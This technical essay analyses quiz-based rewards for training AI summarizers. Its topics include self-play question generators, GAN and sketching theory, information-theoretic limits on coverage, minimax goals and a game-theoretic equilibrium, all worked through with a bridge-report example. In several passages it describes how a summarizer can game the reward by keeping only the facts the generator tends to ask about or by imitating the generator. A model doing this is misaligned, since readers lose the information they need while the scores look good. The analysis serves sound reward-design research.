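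Vocabulary blocking made the questioner's own answers less accurate by roughly 7%. At the larger size, it still produced more correct questions overall, 325 instead of 163 in the final round, because many more questions had a suitable difficulty. The questions also became more varied in meaning, not just in wording. In a document quiz, however, the blocked words could include names or technical terms that a question needs.

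A different approach ties the questions to outside evidence. In *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the question writer, called the examiner, uses a search engine to find facts and builds each question and its answer from them. If a student model answers correctly in k of n attempts, the examiner's reward for difficulty is

$$r = \frac{n-k}{n-1} \quad \text{if } 0 < k < n$$

and zero if every attempt or no attempt succeeds. The reward is highest when exactly one attempt is right. A question that nobody can answer earns nothing, which removes the simplest way to profit from impossible questions.

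With an eight-billion-parameter model, π-Play's scores on seven question-answering benchmarks totaled 280.3, versus 274.9 for the best earlier self-play method. The average gain is less than one point per benchmark, and some of it may come from a separate teacher model that guides the student using the examiner's search record. The examiner must also search for evidence while writing each question, which takes more computation than writing one from memory.

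This reward would work badly with multiple-choice quizzes. Suppose the summary gives no help and the examinee guesses on all five attempts at a question with four options. The expected reward for difficulty is then 0.64, while the highest possible for a question of any difficulty is 0.67. The generator could therefore do almost as well with a question that has no valid answer as with a carefully chosen hard one. Short written answers largely avoid this problem, because guesses rarely succeed.

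A co-trained questioner can keep changing. Li, He and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of R-Diverse's five rounds and gave them all to the same fixed solvers. The solver saved after the first round answered 55.0% of the first sample correctly but only 41.0% of the fifth. The questioner had kept moving towards problems that were harder for this solver. GPT-4o supplied the reference answers, so some of the decline could come from faulty questions or errors in those answers. Harder questions also aren't necessarily less predictable.

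### Applying this to a summary quiz

A quiz about a document has one advantage over R-Zero: the document can expose a faulty question. Before rewarding the generator, a developer can have the examinee answer the question from the full document D. The generator's reward would then be

$$a(D,q)\,\big(1-a(S,q)\big)$$

This reward is 1 only if the examinee succeeds with the document and fails with the summary. Questions that have wrong reference answers or that the document can't answer would usually get no reward. Computing the reward takes one more attempt per question, over a much longer text. Comparing several attempts with each text would also reduce the reward for multiple-choice questions that the examinee sometimes guesses correctly.

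The check doesn't filter out trivial questions. The examinee can find the inspection date in the full report but not in a summary that leaves it out, so a question about the date passes. Co-training with this reward could keep the questions valid while moving them steadily towards details that no reader wants. To prevent that, the developer would need to restrict or weight the questions by importance, which the generator can't learn from the examinee's failures.

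A developer can also adapt the predictor test described earlier to measure how predictable a co-trained generator remains. One predictor would train on questions from a saved version of the generator, then try to predict the next version's questions about new documents. A second predictor would do the same with access to recent summaries. If only the second did well, the generator would be changing its questions in a regular response to what the summarizer leaves out, as in the two-topic cycle. If the first also did well, the generator would have kept patterns that a summarizer could learn from the rewards alone.

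## How the relative capacity of generator and summarizer decides the outcome

How well a summarizer can learn a generator's patterns depends partly on their relative ability. Model size is one factor, but several others can also give one side the advantage, and a developer can change each of them separately.

### What capacity consists of

Model strength limits which questions a generator can produce. A weak model might only generate questions about names and dates, while a stronger one could generate a question about whether the crack in the north pier is the reason for the ban on heavy lorries. A developer can also get better questions without a larger model. In SummQ, Wang and colleagues use agents to merge several candidate quizzes and rank the results by coverage, difficulty and clarity. The prompts for these steps include the document and the candidate quizzes, but not the summary.

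A generator's access to information can matter more than its strength. Suppose the summary of the bridge report keeps two of the five facts, chosen at random. A generator that can't see the summary will ask about a missing fact three times in five, however strong it is. A much weaker generator that can compare the summary with the report could ask about a missing fact every time. Jeong and colleagues give their scoring model a similar advantage. During training it reads the correct answers to the upcoming questions, which the summarizer never sees.

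More questions per summary make it more likely that a quiz exposes an omission. If the generator asks about a missing fact with probability u, the chance that at least one of n independent questions is about it is

$$1-(1-u)^n$$

The skewed generator asks about the lorry warning with probability 0.1, so five questions would expose its absence 41% of the time and twenty would do so 88% of the time. The average reward stays the same, though, so a longer quiz doesn't give the summarizer more reason to keep the warning. If u is zero, no number of questions will expose the omission.

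When both models train, the outcome depends on how often each one updates. In the game with two topics and room for one, if the generator updates so often that it always asks about the topic the summary is more likely to omit, each summarizer update moves the summarizer back towards an even split, and the summarizer stays within about one step of that split. If the summarizer updates much more often than the generator, the questions stay close to an even split, and the summaries swing between always keeping one topic and always keeping the other. A developer who wants a stable summarizer from this game should therefore update the generator more often than the summarizer.

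The examinee's ability also affects the score. Jeong and colleagues derive an identity that separates its contribution from the summary's. With S for the summary, D for the document, Y for the correct answers and q(Y | S) for the probability that a scoring model gives those answers after reading the summary, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid S)] = I(Y;D\mid S) + H(Y\mid D) + \Delta$$

The left side is the measured loss. On the right, I(Y;D | S) is the information about the answers that the document contains and the summary lacks. H(Y | D) is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full document, and Δ is how far the scoring model falls short of an ideal reader of the same summary. Only I(Y;D | S) measures what the summary left out. If the scoring model is weak, a summarizer can also improve its score by reducing Δ, for example by using phrasing that the scoring model handles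 well.

The summarizer and the examinee can differ in strength. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) pairs a 1.7-billion-parameter summarizer with a 4-billion-parameter solver. The summarizer condenses the solver's work on competition mathematics problems so that the solver can continue from the summary. Training improved the summaries on all four of the paper's automatic measures. But when the reward also penalized length, the median summary was 139 tokens long and accuracy fell sharply, so the smaller summarizer still needed to write longer summaries to help the larger solver.

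### When both roles use the same model

A developer might use the same base model for the generator and the summarizer, with different instructions for each. The summarizer then has nearly everything it needs to imitate the generator. It can generate its own questions about the report and keep the answers in its summary.

The model needs no special insight into itself to do this, since it can already write practice questions. Suppose the bridge summarizer writes questions with the same probabilities as the skewed generator until they cover two different facts, then keeps those two. On average, its summary would score 0.53 on the quiz and 0.28 with readers, while two facts chosen at random would score 0.40 on both. If it wrote many more questions and kept the two most common topics, it would nearly always keep the inspector's name and the inspection date, the pair that scores highest on this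 quiz and lowest with readers. It could do this before any quiz-based training.

In practice the imitation would be less exact. The generator's instructions may produce questions that the summarizer wouldn't think of by itself, especially if they include a reader profile chosen at random for each quiz. A summarizer that has to write its summary immediately can't list practice questions first, so training would have to teach it to use the same knowledge without writing the questions down. And if the two copies train separately, they become less alike, so the summarizer's guesses would gradually go out of date.

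If the generator and summarizer share one set of weights, the summarizer's imitation of the generator stays current, because each update to the generator also changes the summarizer. The updates could interfere with each other, because one role earns its reward when the examinee succeeds and the other when it fails.

Careful human writers also ask themselves questions. If the model's questions resemble those of readers, imitating the generator will improve the summary. But both roles share the same blind spots. If the model doesn't identify the lorry warning as important, the generator won't ask about it and the summarizer won't keep it, so the quiz score won't reflect the omission.

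Using a generator from another model family should reduce this problem, at least on broad subjects, where Alharbi and colleagues found no close matches between two models' competency questions. However, the case against using the same model for both roles is based on argument rather than experiment.

### A weak questioner and the lesson from image networks

The best-developed theory of a weak examiner comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The image maker uses the discriminator's verdicts to improve, and it wins when the discriminator can do no better than guess. (Researchers call the image maker the "generator", but its counterpart in a summary quiz is the summarizer. The question generator corresponds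 to the discriminator.)

If the discriminator is powerful enough and has enough examples, a win for the generator means that its images have nearly the same distribution as the real ones. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that a win means much less when the discriminator has only p parameters.

Their argument resembles the earlier one about fixed question lists, with m random real images in place of the questions and possible discriminators in place of the candidate summaries. If a discriminator scores every image between 0 and 1, the probability that its average score on those m images differs by more than ε from its average on all real images is again at most 2exp(−2mε²).

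The p parameters have infinitely many possible settings, but a tiny change to them barely changes the scores. It is therefore enough to check a finite grid of settings, with roughly (C/ε)^p points, where C depends on how sensitive the scores are to the parameters. Adding up the chances of failure over the whole grid gives at most about

$$2\left(\frac{C}{\epsilon}\right)^{p} e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

Once m is larger than about p/ε², up to constants and logarithmic factors, every discriminator of this size gives nearly the same average score to the m images as to the full distribution. An image maker that produced only those m images could therefore win.

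For a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, that is about 100 million images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. There are far more possible pictures of human faces than that. Showing the discriminator more real images wouldn't help, because it is limited by how many different tests it can apply. A discriminator without this limit could perfectly distinguish any finite collection of images from a continuous distribution.

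The theorem proves that an image maker can win with limited variety, but it doesn't prove that training will lead to this result. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) tested whether it happens in practice, using the birthday paradox. If a network can produce N images with equal probability, a sample of about √N is likely to contain a duplicate. They used a program to find the most similar pairs of images in each sample, then checked by eye whether they were nearly identical.

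When a common type of GAN was trained on celebrity photographs, at least half of its samples of about 400 faces contained duplicates. This suggests that the network could produce only about 160,000 different faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so photographs in the training data. The duplicates didn't closely match any training photographs, so the network wasn't simply memorizing them. A question generator can similarly write new quiz questions that lack variety.

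Arora and Zhang then trained GANs with discriminators of eight widths, from 16 to 128. A discriminator's size grows with the square of its width, so the largest was about 64 times the size of the smallest. The variety of the images grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. They suggest that beyond a certain point, extra width may add little useful capacity unless other features, such as depth, change too. They call this a crude first test that needs more extensive experiments. The networks are also old, and a few images that appear unusually often could produce duplicates even if the total variety were large.

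A summary can score well against a limited question generator by keeping only what the generator can ask about. If a generator could ask only for the inspector's name and the inspection date, a summary with those two facts would get a perfect score, no matter how long the quiz was.

The comparison shouldn't be taken much further, because the theorem concerns the variety of a whole distribution of images, while a summary is one text with a limited budget. An image generator is also meant to produce variety, whereas a summarizer that always keeps the weight restriction may be doing its job well. Even a weak question generator may ask about more facts than the summary can hold, and then how often it asks each question also matters. So the theorem can't predict how many facts a summary will keep, and the experiment gives no reason to expect summary quality to rise in proportion to the size of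 the question generator.

### A strong questioner and the lesson from sketches

The closest theory for a strong questioner concerns sketches, compact summaries of data that can approximately answer certain queries. An internet provider might use one to estimate traffic statistics without storing every packet. A linear sketch represents the data as a list x of n numbers, multiplies it by a matrix A with far fewer than n rows, and keeps only the result, Ax.

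A simple sketch estimates the sum of the squares of the entries of x. It chooses a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1, for each entry, and stores a single number, c, which is the sum of s_i x_i. The square of c has the right average because

$$\mathbb{E}[c^2]=\sum_i x_i^2+\sum_{i\ne j}\mathbb{E}[s_i s_j]\,x_i x_j=\sum_i x_i^2$$

The terms with two different entries average to zero because their signs are independent.

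An attacker who never sees the signs can still learn them from the answers. With lists of 100 entries, the attacker submits a list with a 1 in the first position, a 1 in one other position and zeros elsewhere. The true answer is 2, but the sketch gives 4 if the two signs agree and 0 if they don't. After doing this for each of the other 99 positions, the attacker knows which signs match the first. The attacker then submits a list with a 1 in every matching position. If there are 50 of these, the true answer is 50 and the sketch gives 2,500.

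One stored number is a poor estimator even before the attack, so practical sketches average many of them. But *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) shows that averaging gives only limited protection. If a sketch has r rows and reports the squared length of Ax, an attacker can break it with a number of queries proportional to r, followed by two more based on the earlier answers.

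They also present a broader theorem about estimating how many entries in a list are nonzero. It applies to linear sketches whose matrices meet a technical condition that all known sketching algorithms satisfy. No matter how the sketch turns Ax into an answer, an attacker can find a distribution of inputs on which it often fails. The attacker uses adaptive queries, which are based on earlier answers, and the number needed is at most polynomial in r.

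A linear sketch can handle far more fixed queries than adaptive ones. When estimating a list's length to within a constant relative error, a random sketch with k rows can handle a number of fixed queries exponential in k. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, prove that about k² adaptive queries, up to logarithmic factors, can break any linear sketch. This limit holds even if the program that answers the queries has unlimited computing power, knows the matrix and the attacker's method, and changes its approach after every query. A stronger examinee likewise couldn't recover facts missing from a summary, except by already knowing or guessing them.

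A sketch needs more space to be robust to adaptive queries. Woodruff and Zhou describe a general method that keeps many independent copies of a sketch and answers each query with the median of their answers plus some random noise, so that no answer reveals much about any single copy. If an ordinary sketch takes space S, handling Q adaptive queries takes about S√Q, again up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 queries, that is about 100 times the space, still much less than using a new copy for each query. For the bridge report, a hundred summaries of 150 tokens would contain 15,000 tokens, probably more than the ten-page report itself.

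*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) shows that when data can only be added, robust algorithms for several standard problems need only slightly more space than ordinary ones. These algorithms rely on the fact that an approximate count of a growing collection rarely has to change, so most answers can repeat the previous one and reveal little. Woodruff and Zhou describe a compact robust method for estimating sums of squares when data can be deleted. The severe limits therefore apply to linear sketches, not to compression in general, and a language model's summary isn't a linear function of the document.

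In the attacks on linear sketches, each query is a new list that passes through the same hidden matrix. The closest counterpart is a question generator that learns from quiz scores what an unchanging summarizer tends to omit across documents. A summarizer that scores well on questions chosen in advance may still score poorly against such a generator.

Finding an omission in a single summary is much easier than breaking a sketch. A generator that can't see the bridge summary could ask one question about each of the five facts, and the scores would show which three are missing. If the summarizer chose facts at random for each new summary, those scores would not identify the next summary's omissions. A developer could also slow the generator's learning by giving it only rounded or noisy scores, much as Thresholdout limits what an analyst learns from a holdout set. But the generator would then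 take longer to find serious omissions.

In this theory, a question generator that can see the summary corresponds to a stronger attacker, one that can see the sketch's stored data and random choices. Woodruff and Zhou report that length estimation is then generally impossible in much less space than the data itself. Cryptography can still make some tasks possible if the attacker has limited computing power. It can't protect a summary in the same way, because a summary has to be readable, and even a weak model can often notice that a fact is missing from a short text.

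### Why a stronger generator may ask worse questions

Rewarding a generator for the examinee's failures can lead it to generate questions about trivial details, and a stronger generator can find more of these details. Wang and colleagues rank quizzes partly by difficulty, which could worsen the problem if coverage and clarity don't offset it.

Harder questions can also use up more of the budget. Suppose a strong generator asks how much of the repair period had passed by the inspection date. Answering requires both the repair deadline and the inspection date. With room for two facts, the summarizer would have to drop the lorry warning and the crack to answer this one question, and its score with readers would fall from 0.75 to 0.1875. Checking the question against the document wouldn't remove it, because it is valid and the examinee could answer it from the full report.

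In the self-play experiments in mathematics, some hard questions turned out to be faulty, and a strong generator may produce faults that a weaker checking model doesn't detect. If the examinee is weak, though, a check based on its answers could reject a good question because the examinee can't answer it even with the whole report.

A stronger model can still be useful if a developer directs it at readers' needs. It may be better at working out that a lorry driver needs the weight restriction, and the developer can ask it to prioritize questions accordingly.

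The table compares generators that are weaker than the summarizer, share its base model, or are stronger than it. In the cases where the generator cannot see the summary, it reads the document and may learn from earlier scores. The theory and experiments in the last column are about other systems, so they support the expected results for summaries only by analogy.

| Generator | Sees the summary? | Expected result | Support |
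|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | No | The summary keeps what the generator can ask about and may drop the rest | GAN theory and one crude experiment |
| Weaker | Yes | The quiz exposes omissions the generator can recognize, but others cost the summarizer nothing | Argument |
| Same base model | No | The summarizer can anticipate the questions by asking itself what it would ask, and both roles share blind spots | Argument |
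| Same base model | Yes | The generator can ask about most omissions, but shared blind spots remain | Argument |
| Stronger | No | The generator learns from scores what the summarizer tends to omit, unless the summaries vary unpredictably | Theory of adaptive queries to linear sketches |
| Stronger | Yes | The generator finds an omission almost every time, so scores approach zero and questions may become obscure or invalid | Theory of attackers who see a sketch's stored data; experiments on invalid questions in mathematical self-play; argument for obscure questions |

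## Coverage of all reasonable questions as a worst-case goal

A generator that sees the summary and always asks about something missing judges the summary by its worst answer. A developer can adopt this standard on purpose, but count only reasonable questions, meaning those the summary ought to support. If Q is the set of reasonable questions, minimax coverage is the goal of choosing the summary

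$$S^{*}=\arg\max_{S}\ \min_{q\in Q}\ a(S,q)$$

from all those that fit the budget. The quiz reward is an average instead. So is the goal that Shi (2026), in *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*, sets for compressing a language model's memory of a document, which is the best expected score over future questions whose distribution nobody knows yet. With an average, a summary can make up for failing one question by answering others. With minimax coverage it can't.

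### Worst score and largest regret

If a(S, q) is either 0 or 1, the minimum is 1 when the summary answers every question in Q and 0 otherwise. In the bridge example, each summary includes only two of the five facts, so all ten possible pairs score 0 and the goal gives no reason to prefer the lorry warning to the inspector's name. Choosing a pair at random gives each fact a 0.4 chance of inclusion, so the worst expected score rises to 0.4, as long as the question doesn't depend on which pair was chosen. But the average score on readers' questions is also 0.4, well below the 0.75 that was possible.

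A single impossible question causes more trouble. If Q includes a request for every measurement in a long table, the minimum is 0 for any short summary. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each result with the best that any summary S′ of the same length could achieve on that question:

$$\min_{S}\ \max_{q\in Q}\Big[\max_{S'} a(S',q)-a(S,q)\Big]$$

A question that no summary within the budget can answer then contributes zero.

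The two goals can also conflict over groups of readers. Suppose lorry drivers ask about the warning and the crack equally often. An archivist asks about the inspector's name 20% of the time, the inspection date 20% of the time, and otherwise about tables too long to fit in any summary. The best possible score is 1 for the drivers and 0.4 for the archivist.

| Facts kept | Drivers' score | Archivist's score | Lowest score | Largest regret |
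|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and crack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Warning and name | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Name and date | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

Minimax coverage uses half the summary for the inspector's name, because the archivist's score is low whatever the summary contains. Minimax regret keeps the warning and the crack, so the summary answers none of the archivist's questions. A developer may or may not find that acceptable.

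### What full coverage costs

Research on random access codes gives a lower limit on the length of a summary that must be ready for any question. These codes compress a string of bits so that a receiver can later recover any one of them with a good chance of success. As *Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) explains, the sender doesn't know which bit the receiver will need, so it can't send only that bit. Similarly, a summarizer that doesn't know the question can't include only the information needed to answer it.

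Suppose a document consists of n independent facts, each equally likely to be a yes or a no, and the summary holds m bits. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, prove that the examinee can answer every question with a probability p above one half only if

$$m\ \ge\ n\,\big(1-H(p)\big),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

In the proof, the examinee has n bits of uncertainty before reading the summary. If it can then answer a question about each fact correctly with probability p, at most H(p) bits of uncertainty remain per fact, or nH(p) bits in total. The summary must have supplied the difference, which can't exceed the summary's length of m bits.

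At p = 0.9, H(p) is about 0.47, so the summary needs at least 0.53 bits per fact. The obvious method uses more: it stores 80% of the facts exactly and lets the examinee guess the rest, which gives 90% correct answers for 0.8 bits per fact. A code can use fewer bits by spreading the errors over all the facts. It uses a catalogue of strings chosen so that every possible document differs from some entry in about a tenth of its facts, and the summary gives the number of that entry. Ambainis and colleagues show that a code of this kind, with some random shuffling so that no fact is always among the errors, needs on the order of log n more bits in total than the minimum.

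For very small documents, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy can be wide. If a document contains two yes-or-no facts and the summary is one bit, storing the first fact gives an average accuracy of 0.75, but the second fact is still a guess. Ambainis and colleagues prove that no one-bit code guarantees better than 0.5 on both facts if the summarizer and the reader haven't agreed on any random choices beforehand.

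A 500-token summary with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can hold at most 500 × log₂(100,000), or about 8,300 bits, which is enough for about 15,600 yes-or-no facts at 90% accuracy. But most strings of tokens are nonsense. Under the rough assumption that readable English holds about four bits per token, the summary holds about 2,000 bits, or about 3,800 such facts.

Even that is an upper limit. A date within a ten-year period takes nearly 12 bits by itself, and the MaxIM variant that included the most claims averaged only 63 in up to 500 tokens. On the other hand, facts in real documents are seldom independent, so a real report may need fewer bits than its number of facts suggests. For example, an examinee that reads about a ban on heavy lorries can guess that the inspectors found damage.

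It would be easy to blame this cost on the worst-case standard, but an average over equally likely questions costs just as much. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) gives a version of the limit for success rates that differ from fact to fact, provided none is below one half:

$$m\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-H(p_i)\big)$$

The function 1 − H(p) is convex, so for a given average success rate, the sum is smallest when all the rates are equal. An average success rate of 0.9 therefore also requires at least n(1 − H(0.9)) bits.

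A summary needs fewer bits to score well when the questions are unevenly distributed. Suppose a document contains 10,000 yes-or-no facts and a generator asks about the same 100 of them 90% of the time. A summary that stores those 100 facts in 100 bits and leaves the other answers to guesswork scores 0.95. If all 10,000 facts were equally likely to come up, scoring 0.95 would take at least 7,100 bits. This difference makes targeting attractive when summaries must be short, whether or not readers care about the same 100 facts.

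### Deciding which questions are reasonable

If Q contains every question the document can answer, no short summary does well. The ideal summary therefore depends on who chooses Q and how.

One option is to weight each question by its importance, w(q), and make the most serious omission as small as possible:

$$\min_{S}\ \max_{q\in Q}\ w(q)\,\big(1-a(S,q)\big)$$

The five facts in the bridge example have importance weights of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. If a summary includes the warning and the crack, the most important fact it omits is the repair deadline, which has a weight of 2. Every other pair omits a fact with a weight of 4 or 8. With these weights, the pair readers want is the best choice under the worst-case goal. However, someone has to supply the weights for each document, and a model that assigns them may have the same preferences as a model that writes questions.

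A developer could instead list groups of readers and count only the score of the worst-served group. This requires knowing what each group asks but not how large it is, so it protects a minority that an average would neglect. However, it also lets any listed group hold down the overall score. Half the summary went to the archivist instead of the drivers because the archivist had unusual interests and a low maximum score. This method also doesn't protect groups that the developer didn't list.

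Collecting questions from people provides evidence about readers in place of guesses, but a sample of questions is much better for estimating an average than for finding a worst case. If one question in a thousand concerns a weight limit, a collection of 1,000 independent questions has a 37% chance of containing none about it. A developer could reduce this risk by interviewing drivers separately, but that would mean listing groups of readers again.

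A declared purpose narrows Q in advance, at the extreme to a single question. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how well an agent can answer other questions after shortening its text for the one at hand. For each of 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with several questions per paragraph, a model saw one question and kept the sentences it judged necessary to answer it. With a quarter of the tokens left, accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher than after deleting sentences at random. On the other questions, the difference was too small to detect.

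That average combines a 4.3-point gain on later questions that relied on some of the same sentences with a 2.9-point loss on those that relied on none of them. Written summaries showed a similar contrast. Summaries that two models wrote for unknown later questions beat random deletion on those questions by 7.6 and 10.9 points. When the same models wrote for the known question, one did 2.9 points worse than random deletion on the later questions, and the other showed no detectable gain.

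On records of customer-service agents, by contrast, selecting text for the next action raised accuracy on later questions by 22.3 points. Those questions were all about which identifier, such as an order number, a later action would use, so preparing for one helped with the rest. A narrow purpose can therefore be safe when the later questions are similar, but a developer has to know beforehand that they will be.

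### A goal without the questions

A stated goal is broader than one question but narrower than the whole document. *GACC-Bench* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models compress a text for such a goal without seeing the questions. The benchmark has 281 source texts, including reports, meetings, code and records of software agents. Models wrote questions about each text, grouped those that served a common purpose, and described each purpose in a sentence. After automatic checks and review by human experts, 2,571 questions remained under 500 goals, with at least four per goal.

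The compressor receives the text, one goal and a token budget. A fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answers the questions from the compressed text, and the same model grades the answers. Micro accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. Macro accuracy is the share of goals for which it answers every question correctly. If S_g is the compressed text for goal g, Q_g is the set of its questions and G is the number of goals, then

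$$\text{Macro}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\ \min_{q\in Q_g} a(S_g,q)$$

This is an average over goals of a worst case within each goal.

| Text the examinee reads | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.46% | 0.20% |
| Best compressed text, 5% budget | 42.86% | 6.00% |
| Best compressed text, 10% budget | 57.41% | 14.80% |
| Full text | 99.38% | 96.80% |

Ten models served as compressors. At the 5% budget, GPT-6.1-Sol had the best Micro figure and GPT-6-Astra had the best Macro figure. Even with a 10% budget and a stated goal, the best compressors fully covered only about one goal in seven.

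Some of the gap between the two measures arises because five successes are less likely than one. If each question had an independent 57.41% chance of success, all five would succeed only 6% of the time. The actual figure of 14.80% is higher, so successes tend to occur on the same texts, perhaps because some texts are easier to compress. *A Hypercontractive Inequality for Matrix-Valued Functions* (2007) studies codes from which a reader must recover any k of the encoded bits together. When k is a small part of the total and the code is very short relative to the data it encodes, the chance of success approaches 2^(−k), the same as guessing.

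The questions are also demanding. One about property seizures in New York asks for four details on each of two projects, and the grader accepts only complete answers. A compressed text with a low Macro score may therefore still answer a reader's simpler questions.

Stating the right goal made a large difference when Liu and colleagues tested 62 texts with two goals each. At the 10% budget, GPT-6.1-Sol's compressed texts supported 57.45% of answers when the model was given the right goal, 27.19% when it was given no goal, and 20.12% when it was given the text's other goal. The three conditions ranked in the same order for all six models at both budgets.

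The benchmark's construction probably exaggerates these differences. A model wrote each goal after seeing the questions, so the goal may describe them better than a user could before thinking of any questions. The checks also removed goals that covered information requested under another goal for the same text. Real purposes overlap more. For example, a summary written for maintenance engineers would probably also contain something useful to drivers. Still, the drop under the wrong goal shows how much a badly chosen Q can hurt performance.

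### Rebuilding the source instead of asking questions

A developer can avoid choosing Q by asking for a compressed text from which a model can rebuild the source. If the rebuilding is perfect, the model can answer any question it could have answered from the original. Most research on this idea compresses a model's key-value cache rather than written text. The cache holds numbers that the model stores for each token it reads and uses as it writes. KVzip, one well-known method, has the model repeat the document and keeps the cache entries that the model attends to most as it does.

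Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, compared KVzip with their own compressors, which turn text into a shorter sequence of vectors. On RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks, the model scored 94.49 when given the full text of about 4,000 tokens.

| Compression | KVzip | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| To a quarter | 94.43 | 93.44 |
| To an eighth | 90.27 | 89.19 |
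| To a sixteenth | 62.73 | 77.01 |

Reconstructing the source from a summary is a good substitute for answering all reasonable questions when the summary has room for nearly everything in the source, but a much worse substitute when the summary is shorter.

Reconstruction also has a weakness as a training task. In early experiments, Li, McLeish and colleagues trained only on reconstruction, and the model learned to reproduce whole texts almost without error but couldn't do anything else with the compressed version, much like the cartridges that could reproduce their documents. When they trained only on predicting the next stretch of text, the model could use the content but lost exact strings, so they mixed the two tasks. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) adds reconstruction to training on queries unrelated to the text, because such queries alone give too little guidance to preserve fine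 detail.

Synthetic questions are another substitute for the unknown ones. The model writes questions about the document, and the compressor keeps the information needed to answer them. Li, McLeish and colleagues note that the developers of one cache method, Attention Matching, found little benefit from using such questions in addition to a prompt to repeat the text. They left the questions out of their own RULER tests to save time.

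Shi reaches a less favourable view of reconstruction by testing much smaller budgets. With 3% of the cache left, a method that has the model reread the entire document scored 31.5 on RULER, against 96.5 without compression. Shi's own method, Attic, scored 73.4. It has the model reread only selected parts, mostly unusual words and numbers, along with six questions the model has written and answered. At a 10% budget, the gap between the two methods was only 1.1 points. Rereading everything scored lower because it gives no part of the text priority. With 5% of the cache left, it kept only 6% to 7% of the entries for the correct answer on most tasks, about what random deletion would have kept.

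The questions contributed only a small part of Attic's gain, although Shi compares it to a student who learns more from self-testing than from rereading. Adding questions to a full rereading raised the 3% score from 31.5 to 35.4. Rereading only the unusual parts, without questions, scored 67.0, and adding questions raised that to 72.2. RULER also suits this kind of selection, because many of its tasks hide a few odd facts in ordinary prose. Attic did worst on two tasks whose texts consist entirely of lists of facts. The bit limit would lead one to expect this, because there is little to select when every fact is equally likely to come up.

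Shi also argues that lack of space isn't the problem, because a 5% cache chosen with knowledge of the question and its answer scored 93.5 out of 94.7. But that cache had to serve only one question, so the test doesn't show that 5% is enough for all the questions people might ask about the same document.

### Whether worst-case coverage produces lists of details

A summary has to leave things out, so a standard that penalizes every omission seems unsuited to judging one. Under plain minimax coverage, which scores a summary by its worst-answered question, omitting an inspection date counts as much as omitting a warning. The easiest way to improve the score is to add more facts, even if the summary ends up reading like an index.

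Yao and colleagues provide some evidence that this helps with broad questions. One compressor they tested, LLMLingua-2, deletes individual words without knowing the question and tends to drop words such as "the" and "of" first. On the later MultiRC questions, at a quarter of the original length, it beat random sentence deletion by 12.5 points and the two models' general-purpose summaries by 4.5 and 1.3 points. It kept 48% of the content words in the relevant sentences, compared with 26% for random sentence deletion. A language model answered the questions, and it can make sense of such fragments more easily than a human reader could.

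Denser text isn't always better, even when the reader is a model. On the customer-service records, LLMLingua-2 showed no detectable advantage over random deletion. An order number is useless if part of it is missing, and LLMLingua-2 kept the necessary identifier for 52.3% of later questions, compared with 66.4% for the method that selected whole passages.

Importance weights address most of the objection, since they make the lorry warning count as much as eight inspection dates. Regret addresses less of it. Using regret removes the penalty for omitting a table that could never fit, but a summary is still penalized for omitting the inspector's name, because another summary of the same length could have included it. A developer can multiply regret by importance, or measure it for whole groups of readers, so that small omissions add little to the penalty. None of these changes makes a summary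 pleasant to read. Ordinary sentences use tokens for grammar that could hold more facts, so a developer who wants them has to require them separately and accept somewhat lower coverage.

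## What a summary preserves at equilibrium

Importance weights can also go into the reward of a co-trained generator. Suppose that whenever the generator asks about a fact missing from the summary, it gains a reward equal to the fact's importance and the summarizer loses the same amount. If training goes well, the two models will adjust to each other until they reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. For a small example, game theory can predict which facts the summary would contain at equilibrium.

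A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) introduces the idea with a game about hidden coins. The Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. The Chooser picks a hand and wins whatever is in it. If the Hider uses his left hand with probability y, the Chooser expects y coins from picking left and 2(1 − y) from picking right. When y is 2/3, she expects 2/3 of a coin from either hand.

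By the same calculation, the Chooser should pick the left hand two-thirds of the time, although it holds the smaller prize. If she picked it less often, the Hider could always put one coin there and lose less on average.

A mixed strategy is a plan that gives each action a probability. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value if both players can use mixed strategies. One player can guarantee winning at least this value on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more than this value on average. When both players use strategies that guarantee the value, each strategy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

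### The five facts against a generator that reacts

In the bridge example, the five facts have importance weights of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the summary has room for two. Suppose neither model sees the other's choice before making its own.

Let w_i be the importance of fact i and k_i the probability that the summary keeps it. A generator that asks about fact i then expects to gain w_i(1 − k_i). The summarizer's aim is to make the largest of these five gains, v, as small as possible. It can ignore any fact whose importance is v or less, because a question about that fact can't earn more than v. Every other fact should offer the generator exactly v. If one offered less, the summarizer could keep it slightly less often and use the space to protect the others. Therefore

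$$k_i=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{v}{w_i}\right)$$

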